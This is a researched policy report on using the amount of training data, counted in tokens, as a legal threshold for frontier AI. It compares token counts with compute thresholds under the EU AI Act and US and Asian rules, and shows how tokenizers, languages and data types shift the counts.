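# Training data volume as a regulatory proxy for frontier AI risk

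## What is a training-data threshold?

A training-data threshold is a rule that attaches legal duties to an AI model trained on more than a set amount of data. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Only a developer who trains a language model on more than that must notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and hand over the results.

This example is invented, and existing thresholds mostly use a different quantity. Every threshold regime that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys bases its duties on training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The rule has the same form either way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared for Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and gives more scrutiny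 to whoever exceeds it. In this example, the quantity is training tokens and the value is 15 trillion. A regulator can correct a badly chosen value by changing it, but no value will help if the quantity has little to do with the danger.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, usually billions of adjustable numbers. Before training, these numbers are close to random, and so is the output. The developer collects a very large body of text, and software splits it into tokens. A short common word is usually one token, while a long rare word may be several.

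Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times. The model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The "loss" measures the prediction error, and it falls as training goes on.

Pre-training is the first and largest training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025; reposted by PPC Land, 2025) describe it as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. In post-training, the developer then trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen material, such as examples of good answers (fine-tuning), or uses scores to make highly rated answers more likely (reinforcement learning).

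Post-training can improve a model substantially with little additional compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. It also says that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used for pre-training. The 1% figure predates the heavy reinforcement learning used to train current reasoning models, so it is probably too low for them.

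Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's processing rate to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take that chip roughly a thousand years, so developers run many thousands of chips at once.

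### Tokens as one factor of compute

For many language models a short formula connects these quantities:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

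Take a run of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (a US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26). If the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the model must have had about

10^25 ÷ (6 × 15 × 10^12) ≈ 1.11 × 10^11

parameters, or 111 billion. If the developer used 36 trillion tokens, the same sum gives about 46 billion. Both runs have the same size in compute, with very different amounts of data.

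For a data threshold, it matters more that runs with the same amount of data can differ enormously in compute. The European Commission works through several unnamed small models in an annex to its guidelines. Five of the language models are compared here with the hypothetical 15-trillion-token threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Over 15 trillion tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
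| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | No |
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |

Model C ties for the most data but ranks fourth of the five in compute. Model F falls below the data threshold, although training it took more compute than training Model C or Model D. All five are far below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP; Model C used about 1.3% of that amount. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens would use about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 300 times as much as Model C, yet the 15-trillion-token rule would exempt it.

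A token count gives less information than compute about the scale of a training run, because it leaves out the size of the model. A compute figure captures the product of parameters and data, though it doesn't show how the developer divided the effort between them. The Commission cites combining the two in one number as an advantage of compute, because it allows a single threshold instead of separate ones for model size and data size.

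Heim and Koessler point out that developers try to balance parameters against data according to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to its parameters, data and compute. For a given architecture, they argue, compute therefore gives an indirect indication of how much data the developer used. A regulator could also infer compute from tokens, and use a token count nearly as well as a compute figure, if all developers kept to the same balance, but in the Commission's examples Model A had about 870 training tokens per parameter and Model C had 60,000. These are small models, and the spread among the largest ones may well be narrower, but a regulator could not assume a fixed ratio.

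The formula holds for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent models are sparse, using only a fraction of their parameters for a given token, and for these P should count only the active parameters. The approximation also requires a model that is large relative to the length of text it processes at once. D counts a token again each time the developer repeats it in training, so D can be much larger than the dataset. The formula is still usable for rough estimates, since the Commission accepts compute estimates within 30% of the true figure.

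### Why regulators use proxies

Ideally, a regulator would measure risk directly instead of tokens or FLOP, but this is very hard for general-purpose AI. Heim and Koessler note that there is little historical data and a vast number of possible scenarios, so any estimate has to rely on models and expert judgement. Abilities are somewhat easier to observe than risk, but the Commission judged it infeasible to list precisely what a model must be able to do to count as general-purpose. A regulator can still act by using a proxy, which is an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure.

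Other fields often use thresholds like this. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve as "systemically important" institutions, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes. Size is only a proxy for the damage a bank's failure could do, and a bank with $249 billion is hardly safer than one with $251 billion. Thresholds can also reduce paperwork, since businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties.

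Compute serves as a proxy for risk because more compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. A proxy can also get worse after the law takes effect. For example, as researchers find more efficient training methods, developers can reach the same capabilities with less compute, and a fixed threshold misses models that legislators meant to cover. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats this as a general weakness of legal rules built on proxies and uses compute thresholds as one of its AI examples.

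Researchers disagree about how crude a proxy to accept. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some favour well-designed compute thresholds, some oppose them altogether, and others would accept them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk. The paper describes a trade-off between compute, which developers can measure reliably but which may predict risk poorly, and statistics on how people use a model after release, which may track risk well but are difficult to collect.

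### Selecting models and choosing safeguards

A threshold can do two quite different jobs, and a measure that is good enough for one may be useless for the other.

A training-data threshold can serve as an initial filter. When a model crosses it, the developer notifies the regulator, runs capability evaluations (tests of what the model can do) and assesses the risks. The 15-trillion-token rule at the start of this section is a filter. A threshold can also determine which safeguards the developer must adopt, such as stronger protection against theft of the model or limits on who may use it. A rule of this kind would require those protections for any model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, regardless of the test results.

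Wrongly flagging a harmless model burdens the developer less when the threshold is a filter than when it triggers safeguards directly. A filter may only require the developer to pay for some unnecessary tests, whereas safeguard restrictions last as long as the rule applies. Missing a dangerous model is serious in both cases, since a model below a filter's threshold may get no official attention. Heim and Koessler conclude that legislators should pair crude proxies with cheaper, less definitive duties and keep the costly ones for better proxies. They would use compute only as a filter, then use evaluations and risk assessments to choose the safeguards. They would allow some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be safe.

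This two-stage design has precedents. In its ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and does a fuller study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create.

AI companies tend to use capability thresholds for the second job. These are the most common type of threshold in companies' own safety frameworks, according to the *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A company using one commits to certain protections once its tests show that a model has a specified ability. The Forum regards capabilities as an indirect proxy for risk too, but a more direct one than compute.

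### What makes a good trigger

A trigger is the measured value above which duties begin. Heim and Koessler list six features that make compute useful for setting a trigger, and the same list works equally well for assessing any other candidate measure.

- It tracks risk. Models with higher values should, on the whole, be more dangerous than models with lower ones.
- It is easy to measure. Developers and regulators should be able to arrive at the same number cheaply, and a single number is easier to agree on than a bundle of qualities.
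- It is hard to circumvent. The test is whether a developer can lower the number without also lowering the risk. A benchmark score fails this test if a company can make a model underperform on purpose while its real abilities stay the same.
- Developers know it before deployment, and preferably before training. A duty to protect a model from theft during training is of little use if the developer learns only afterwards that the duty applied.
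- Outsiders can check it. Cloud companies, for instance, can observe how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's trade secrets.
- It is related to cost, so that the duties fall mainly on organisations able to carry them. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $7 million to rent, and ten times that for 10^26, leaving out staff and earlier experiments.

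The last of these concerns fairness and administration more than danger. A cheap model could be a serious threat, and a filter based on cost would tend to miss it. Because the compute a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, a fixed compute threshold also gradually reaches smaller developers.

Other lists overlap heavily with this one. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) say a definition should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear and be flexible. Flexibility is the main addition, but it depends as much on the surrounding law as on the measure. Unless the law lets a regulator revise the threshold, a poor choice stands until the legislature changes it.

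No measure is likely to do well on every feature, because the features conflict with each other. Evaluations of dangerous abilities track risk more closely than compute does, but they are expensive, open to dispute and possible only once a model exists. For a filter, Heim and Koessler prioritize measures that are easy to take and available early, even if they track risk less closely.

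## Where does the law already refer to the amount of training data?

The EU's AI Act refers to the amount of training data in its definition of a general-purpose model, its criteria for systemic risk, and its disclosure rules. None of these provisions sets a number of tokens above which a developer must test or secure a model. The main American rules apply to models based on compute, although California separately requires developers to publish how much data they used.

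### The definition of a general-purpose model

The AI Act puts duties on "providers", the companies or other bodies that develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market. Providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also keep technical documentation, with some exemptions for open-source releases. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

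Training data comes up at the first step, when a provider works out whether its model is general-purpose. Under Article 3(63), such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This includes models trained "with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means that the model learns from raw data, without people labelling the examples. A large dataset is only an example in this definition, so a model trained on little data would still qualify if it were general enough.

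Recital 98 comes closer to a threshold. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but create no duties themselves. Under this one, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general enough to qualify, but the recital gives no figure for the amount of data.

### How the AI Office chose compute

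Recital 98 gives a figure of one billion parameters but doesn't define "a large amount of data", so a company couldn't tell whether its dataset qualified. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, pointed out this gap in April 2025 in the Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*. It proposed a threshold in training compute, which already combines parameter count and the amount of data, rather than adding a token figure to the recital's parameter figure.

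The Office chose compute for mostly practical reasons. Many organisations, some of them small, would have to work out whether the law applied to them, so the Office wanted a criterion they could check easily. It considered benchmarks too immature to classify models reliably. It conceded that compute was an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but thought it the best metric for legal certainty. In explaining the choice, it compared compute with separate measures of model size and data size, but not with a token count alone.

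The Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP of training compute. It would presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if the model was above the threshold and not general-purpose if it was below, though evidence could overturn either presumption. The Office chose 10^22 because it estimated that developers typically used about that much compute to train such models with one billion parameters.

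The consultation closed in May, and in July 2025 the European Commission issued final guidelines that raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP. The Commission explained in a footnote that several of the example models behind the original proposal did not represent the models the Act should cover, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them only for research. It described both the old and new figures as typical for a model with a billion parameters, but for the new figure it specified that the model was trained on a large amount of data.

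Together with the billion parameters, these thresholds imply a value for "a large amount of data", which the Commission did not state. Using the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D from the previous section, with P at one billion:

10^22 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^12 tokens

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

The implied amount therefore rose from about 1.7 trillion tokens to about 17 trillion in three months. The Commission had changed its view of which models were typical, but not of what a model can do after a given amount of training. A token threshold based on typical models would have the same problem.

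The 17 trillion figure also applies only to models with exactly one billion parameters. For larger models, far less data is enough to reach the same compute:

| Parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^22 FLOP | Tokens needed to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 17 trillion |
| 10 billion | 170 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| 100 billion | 17 billion | 170 billion |

Two of the Commission's example models from the previous section show how far this departs from recital 98. Model A easily passes the recital's parameter test and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, a large amount by most standards, but its compute is below the threshold. Model C has fewer parameters than the recital mentions, yet its 36 trillion training tokens take it over 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, so neither result is final. They are also non-binding, and only the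 Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

In these guidelines, the Commission also considers the kind of training data. It treats training on a broad range of natural-language text as a further indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained only to transcribe speech can exceed 10^23 FLOP and still fall outside the definition, because it performs a narrow set of tasks.

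In one passage of the consultation, the AI Office used compute as a proxy for data. It proposed that a company that modifies somebody else's model should take on a provider's duties once the modification uses a third of the compute that makes a model general-purpose. The European Commission reasoned that a modification of that size would probably also involve a significant amount of data, which would justify applying the copyright and training-summary duties to the modifier. Those duties concern data directly, so a token count would have been a more natural measure.

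### Microsoft's case against a data measure

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a short, unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister), argues directly against using data volume. The register's entry on lobbying over the AI Act, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), identifies the filer as Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary. Microsoft sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, a month after the EU consultation had closed. The paper answers one of the consultation's questions, on whether compute is currently the best metric.

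Microsoft's main claim is that data is "far less reliable as a proxy for capability" than compute, because the quality of the data, not its volume, drives performance and risk. The paper gives no evidence for this claim about how models learn, though experiments can test it. The claim is probably too strong as worded, because quality can matter a great deal without making volume irrelevant.

The paper's other arguments are about administration. Microsoft says that methods for measuring the amount of data or indicating its quality have more serious gaps than methods for measuring compute, though it admits that compute has no standard method either. It adds that providers must track compute anyway, for instance to work out a model's energy consumption. These arguments are easier to accept, but they show only that compute is a convenient measure.

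Microsoft's first preference was for capability evaluations, as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. It also asked the EU to raise the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which would have exempted some models from the stricter rules. Microsoft's interest in that change means it is not a neutral judge of proxies, but the Commission had reached the same view of compute before Microsoft filed the paper.

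### Dataset size as a criterion for systemic risk

A general-purpose model can enter the Act's stricter category by two routes. One is the 10^25 FLOP presumption in Article 51(2), which is based on the assumption that a model above that level matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. The amount of data is not a separate criterion. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not belong in the category.

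The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above the threshold. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for it to consider:

- the number of parameters
- "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens"
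- the compute used for training, or related estimates such as cost, time or energy
- the types of input and output
- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities
- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

This is the clearest reference to data volume in the Act, and it gives tokens as a unit of measurement. It doesn't set a number of tokens that would count in favour of designation. The annex does set a number for market reach, where a high impact is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, but it contains no similar presumption for tokens.

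The wording "quality or size" is also loose, and could let the Commission rely on a very large dataset of ordinary text or a small one of exceptional quality. Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, uses the same words and describes designation as "an overall assessment" of the criteria. Dataset size is therefore one of several considerations, and the Act assigns it no specific weight.

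Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly two-thirds of the threshold, so the presumption would not apply. The Commission could cite the unusually large dataset when proposing to designate the model, but it would still have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The evidence for that would come mostly from good evaluation results. The token count would be more useful earlier, as a reason to start examining the model.

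Recital 111 is also cautious about compute, which it calls "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It describes the FLOP figure as an initial threshold and says the Commission should adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so it could add a token figure without a full revision of the Act.

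### Disclosure of dataset size

Most of the Act's practical use of data volume is in its disclosure rules. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The form for this is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), and it has a section on size. For each type of data, the provider ticks one of three ranges:

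| Type of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

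No safety duty depends on which size range a provider reports in the summary. The summary exists mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and the Commission kept the ranges very broad to protect trade secrets. The largest dataset in the middle range for text can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

The figure covers data from every stage of training, including post-training, and adds all the sources together. Providers estimate it after pre-processing (steps such as filtering) but before training begins, so it seems to mean the size of the prepared dataset, not the number of tokens the model processes. On that reading, a developer who trains three times over on 4 trillion tokens would tick the middle range but use 12 trillion tokens in the compute formula. The template also allows providers to leave out "dynamic" datasets, which keep changing, and to measure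 their text in a unit other than tokens.

Elsewhere in the template, the amount of data does trigger a duty, but only to disclose. Providers must name each "large" public dataset, which the European Commission defines as one containing more than 3% of all the publicly available data of a given type used for training. To prevent providers from splitting a dataset to get under 3%, the Commission requires them to measure it whole. Providers must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. Both measures are relative, so a provider could double the size of its whole training set without having to name anything more, as long as the proportions stayed the same.

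A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market when it took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can request information that providers don't publish. Annex XI of the Act includes the number of data points in the technical documentation that providers must keep. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, contains a Model Documentation Form with a field for the size of the data and the unit of measurement. A regulator could therefore start testing a token-based filter with records that many providers should already have. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty under certain conditions,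 unless their models pose systemic risk.

California has a comparable disclosure law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. Developers who make generative AI available to Californians must post a summary of their training datasets, including the number of data points. They may give this number as a general range, with estimates for dynamic datasets. Unlike the EU template, the law doesn't set the ranges, so developers' figures may be hard to compare. It also doesn't use the figures to decide who faces further duties.

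### What developers have published

Compliance in the EU started slowly. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3, respectively, with only brief descriptions of the training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found just five public summaries by 12 January 2026, after an exhaustive search. The number rose as enforcement approached. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 in August. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, and lists another 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one.

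For the leading models, the size field now gives almost no information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) tick the same box, as does Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5. These models' training sets could differ in size by several times without the summaries showing it.

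Small models can reach the top range too. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 entries in July 2026 and found six in the top text range, five in the middle one and none in the lowest. The top group included Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, but also SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face's open model with three billion parameters. Training a model of that size on just over 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If legislators used the template's top range to trigger safety duties, those duties would apply to SmolLM3-3B as well as the frontier models.

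In an earlier post, Maynard wrote that the top range "has already saturated". The sample is small and three of its entries are versions of Microsoft's Phi, but the claim looks right for frontier models. The saturation is partly due to the template's choice of ranges. Boundaries at 20, 40 and 80 trillion tokens would separate large training sets better.

Providers can give more exact figures if they choose. Maynard found that Bria, an image-generation company, wrote "up to 19.2 billion tokens" in the text field, which is near the bottom of the middle range. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gave a figure of about 15 trillion mixed text and visual tokens for Kimi K2.5, but in a technical report rather than the EU template.

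Readers cannot always tell which training the reported range covers. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives one set of answers for Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven models derived from it. NVIDIA ticked the middle range for a version of Nemotron Nano 12B v2 that it had developed from an earlier model, and described the text as instruction tuning, reasoning and question-answering material. The template allows the summary for a modified model to cover only the data used for the modification, so NVIDIA's answer probably leaves out most of the text used to train the finished model. It is therefore not directly comparable with SmolLM3-3B's answer.

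### Rules in the United States and Asia

American rules on frontier models apply to a model based on the compute used to train it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

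This biological rule is an unusual case of training data changing a model's legal treatment, but it depended on the data's type and share, not its amount. The lower threshold would have applied to a developer who trained a model only on 300 billion tokens of protein sequences. It would not have applied to one who trained on 15 trillion tokens, 5% of them protein sequences, because that model was not trained primarily on biological data, even though it used 750 billion tokens of such data, two and a half times as many as the first.

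California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, also uses 10^26. Under SB 53, a foundation model must also have been trained on "a broad data set", and the executive order used similar language. Breadth is different from size, since a dataset of trillions of tokens of computer code would be large but not especially broad. EU legislators wrote "large" instead of "broad", but neither they nor the Americans defined the word they chose, and both set their numerical thresholds in compute.

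South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also bases its safety duties for the most powerful systems on cumulative training compute. China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI services require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, whatever the size of the model. They set requirements for the lawful origin and quality of training data, but no threshold for its volume.

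## What does a token count measure?

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists tokens as a way to measure a dataset, but a token is not a fixed amount of text. Each developer chooses a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and this choice can change the count for the same English text by half. Legislators must also decide which text to count, which can change the total even more.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

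Developers usually create a tokenizer with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure. The developer takes a sample of text and splits it at the spaces, so that no token can cover more than one word. The first tokens are single bytes, the units in which computers store text (an unaccented English letter takes one byte). The software finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the sample and merges it into a new token wherever it appears. It then recounts the pairs and repeats the merging step until the vocabulary, the full set of tokens, reaches a size the developer has chosen, about 130,000 for Llama 3 and 200,000 for GPT-4o.

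The finished tokenizer applies the same merges to any new text. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." is 40 bytes long, so it starts as 40 tokens. If the tokenizer first merges "h" and "e", which occur together in both uses of "the", the sentence drops to 38 tokens. Merging "t" with "he" brings it to 36, and merging "a" with "y" in "way" and "Way" brings it to 34. After all the merges, 13 tokens remain: eleven words, a comma and a full stop.

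Tokenizers leave rare words split into several tokens. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) give the example of the place name "Cottonshopeburnfoot", which becomes five tokens: "Cotton", "shop", "e", "burn" and "foot".

### The same text under different tokenizers

SuperBPE, Liu and colleagues' tokenizer, starts like ordinary BPE but later drops the rule that a token cannot cross a space. Common phrases can then become single tokens, and the Milky Way sentence needs only 7. With vocabularies of 200,000, ordinary BPE averaged 4.45 bytes per token on a large body of text, and SuperBPE averaged 6.63. A larger vocabulary would not have brought ordinary BPE level with SuperBPE, because even a token for every word would have raised its average to only 4.68. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) describes another tokenizer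 whose tokens can be longer than a word. It fits at least 19.7% more bytes into each token than the tokenizers it was compared with.

At those rates, 15 trillion ordinary tokens hold about 67 trillion bytes of text, which SuperBPE would turn into about 10 trillion tokens. A developer could therefore get well below a 15-trillion-token threshold without removing any documents, and the resulting model might be better. Liu and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter models with the same amount of compute, and the SuperBPE model scored 4 percentage points higher on average across 30 tests. Because the models had equal parameters and compute, they must have processed roughly the same number of tokens, so a token threshold would treat the two runs as equal even though the SuperBPE model was trained on more text.

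A new tokenizer can also raise the count. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) ran 1,997 sentences of English news through seven current tokenizers. Six each produced between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens, while the one for Anthropic's latest Claude models produced 84,000. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned customers that a new tokenizer could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input.

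The differences are often smaller than this. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) analyses an experiment in which a researcher trained the same network on the same documents with 85 tokenizers. The counts ranged from 9.0 to 10.5 billion tokens, a gap of about 17%. Most tokenizers probably agree to within about a fifth on English text, but a legal threshold would also have to work for the exceptions, including one leading developer's tokenizer.

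### Differences between languages

The gaps between languages are much larger. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues counted the tokens in 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that had been translated into 200 languages, using 17 tokenizers. With GPT-4's tokenizer, "Have a great day!" took 5 tokens and its Italian translation took 9. Text in Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 15 times as many tokens as the same text in English.

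The same content often takes more tokens in other languages than in English. One cause is that developers build tokenizers from mostly English samples, so other languages get fewer merges. Another is that UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses one to four bytes per character, so text in many non-Latin scripts has more bytes to merge.

Newer tokenizers have narrowed some of these gaps, but unevenly. Serval measured how many tokens a translation needs for each token of the English original:

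| Language | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Mistral) |
| French | 1.31 (Mistral) | 1.58 (Llama 3) |
| Hindi | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) |
| Khmer | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Mistral) |

A Hindi dataset of 1 trillion tokens under Gemma 3's tokenizer would come to about 3.4 trillion under Qwen3's. The effect on the largest models is probably limited, since the vast majority of pre-training documents are in English (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Bolmo*). But a company that specialises in Indian languages could cross a token threshold with far less content than an English-language competitor.

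### Models that read bytes

Some models read bytes directly instead of using a conventional tokenizer. In December 2025 Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all the leading language models still used words and word pieces, but research on byte-level models has continued. A typical token holds about four bytes, so if each byte counted as a token, a dataset of 5 trillion ordinary tokens would contain about 20 trillion.

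The extra units help a model predict text, but less than ordinary tokens do. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that byte-level models predicted text better than conventional models with the same number of parameters, but worse than conventional models trained with the same compute.

Byte-level models also make it less clear what a token is. For the first 30% of training, Wang and colleagues merged every four consecutive bytes into one averaged unit, so their models saw 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 times as many bytes as training tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues' Bolmo models take in single bytes but group them into longer patches before the main network processes them. Either could count as the token, so a law would have to specify which.

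### Images, audio and video

Models that handle images usually divide each picture into small squares and convert each square into a list of numbers, which they process like a text token. They do the same with short slices of sound. They typically treat video as a series of still frames plus the soundtrack.

The number of tokens depends heavily on settings the developer chooses. Google's *Media resolution* lists 280 tokens per image at the low setting for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, 1,120 at the default and 2,240 at the highest. These figures are for customers' inputs, and Google may use different settings in training. But if a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of text and 5 billion images, the images would add 1.4 trillion tokens at the low setting or 11.2 trillion at the highest, for a total of 11.4 trillion or 21.2 trillion.

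Adding the counts together also treats text, audio and video tokens as equivalent. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words. As text, that is roughly 11,000 to 15,000 tokens, using the conversion rate in Google's *Understand and count tokens*. As audio, the same hour is 90,000 to 115,000 tokens, because Google's pages give rates of 25 and 32 tokens per second. As video, it is between 360,000 and about 1.1 million tokens, depending on the resolution. Some of the additional tokens carry information that a transcript lacks, such as tone of voice or what is on a slide, but there is no agreed way to convert them into an equivalent number of text tokens.

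A token count that combines several types of data, like Moonshot AI's for Kimi K2.5, can't be compared with a text-only count unless the developer also publishes the breakdown. The EU's disclosure template avoids this problem by measuring each type of data in its own unit.

### What a legal definition must settle

Even with a single tokenizer and only text, "the number of training tokens" could mean several things, so a law would have to settle at least five questions to define it.

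- Does it count the data a developer collects, the data left after filtering, or the data the model processes in training? Filtering can remove most of what a developer collects. Processing can then raise the count again, because developers sometimes train on the same text more than once.
- Does it cover only pre-training, or post-training as well? Developers draw the line between the two in different places, so a rule limited to pre-training would give them a reason to move data into a later stage.
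- Does it include prompts? In fine-tuning, developers often train the model to predict only the answer. The model still reads the question, and that takes compute, but it doesn't learn to produce it.
- Does it include text that the model writes during reinforcement learning? The model may write many attempts at a problem, which the developer scores and uses to adjust it. This text doesn't exist before training starts, so the developer can only estimate the amount in advance.
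- Does it include data inherited from a base model that somebody else trained? Minixhofer and colleagues made their Bolmo models by converting existing ones, using 39.3 billion tokens, which they put at less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget. With the base model's training included, the count would probably be more than a hundred times higher.

The EU already answers some of these questions in two different ways. The compute formula includes repeats, so the European Commission counts about 10 trillion tokens for an example model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times. The Commission's disclosure template covers the prepared dataset, with dynamic data optional, so a provider would probably report only 61 billion for the same model.

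The rules also differ on training inherited from an earlier model. A provider that builds on existing weights must include the compute used to train them when it works out whether its model poses systemic risk, but the public summary for a modified model can leave out the base model's data. Both approaches suit their purposes, since the compute rules are about capabilities and the summary template is mainly about the rights of copyright holders and others.

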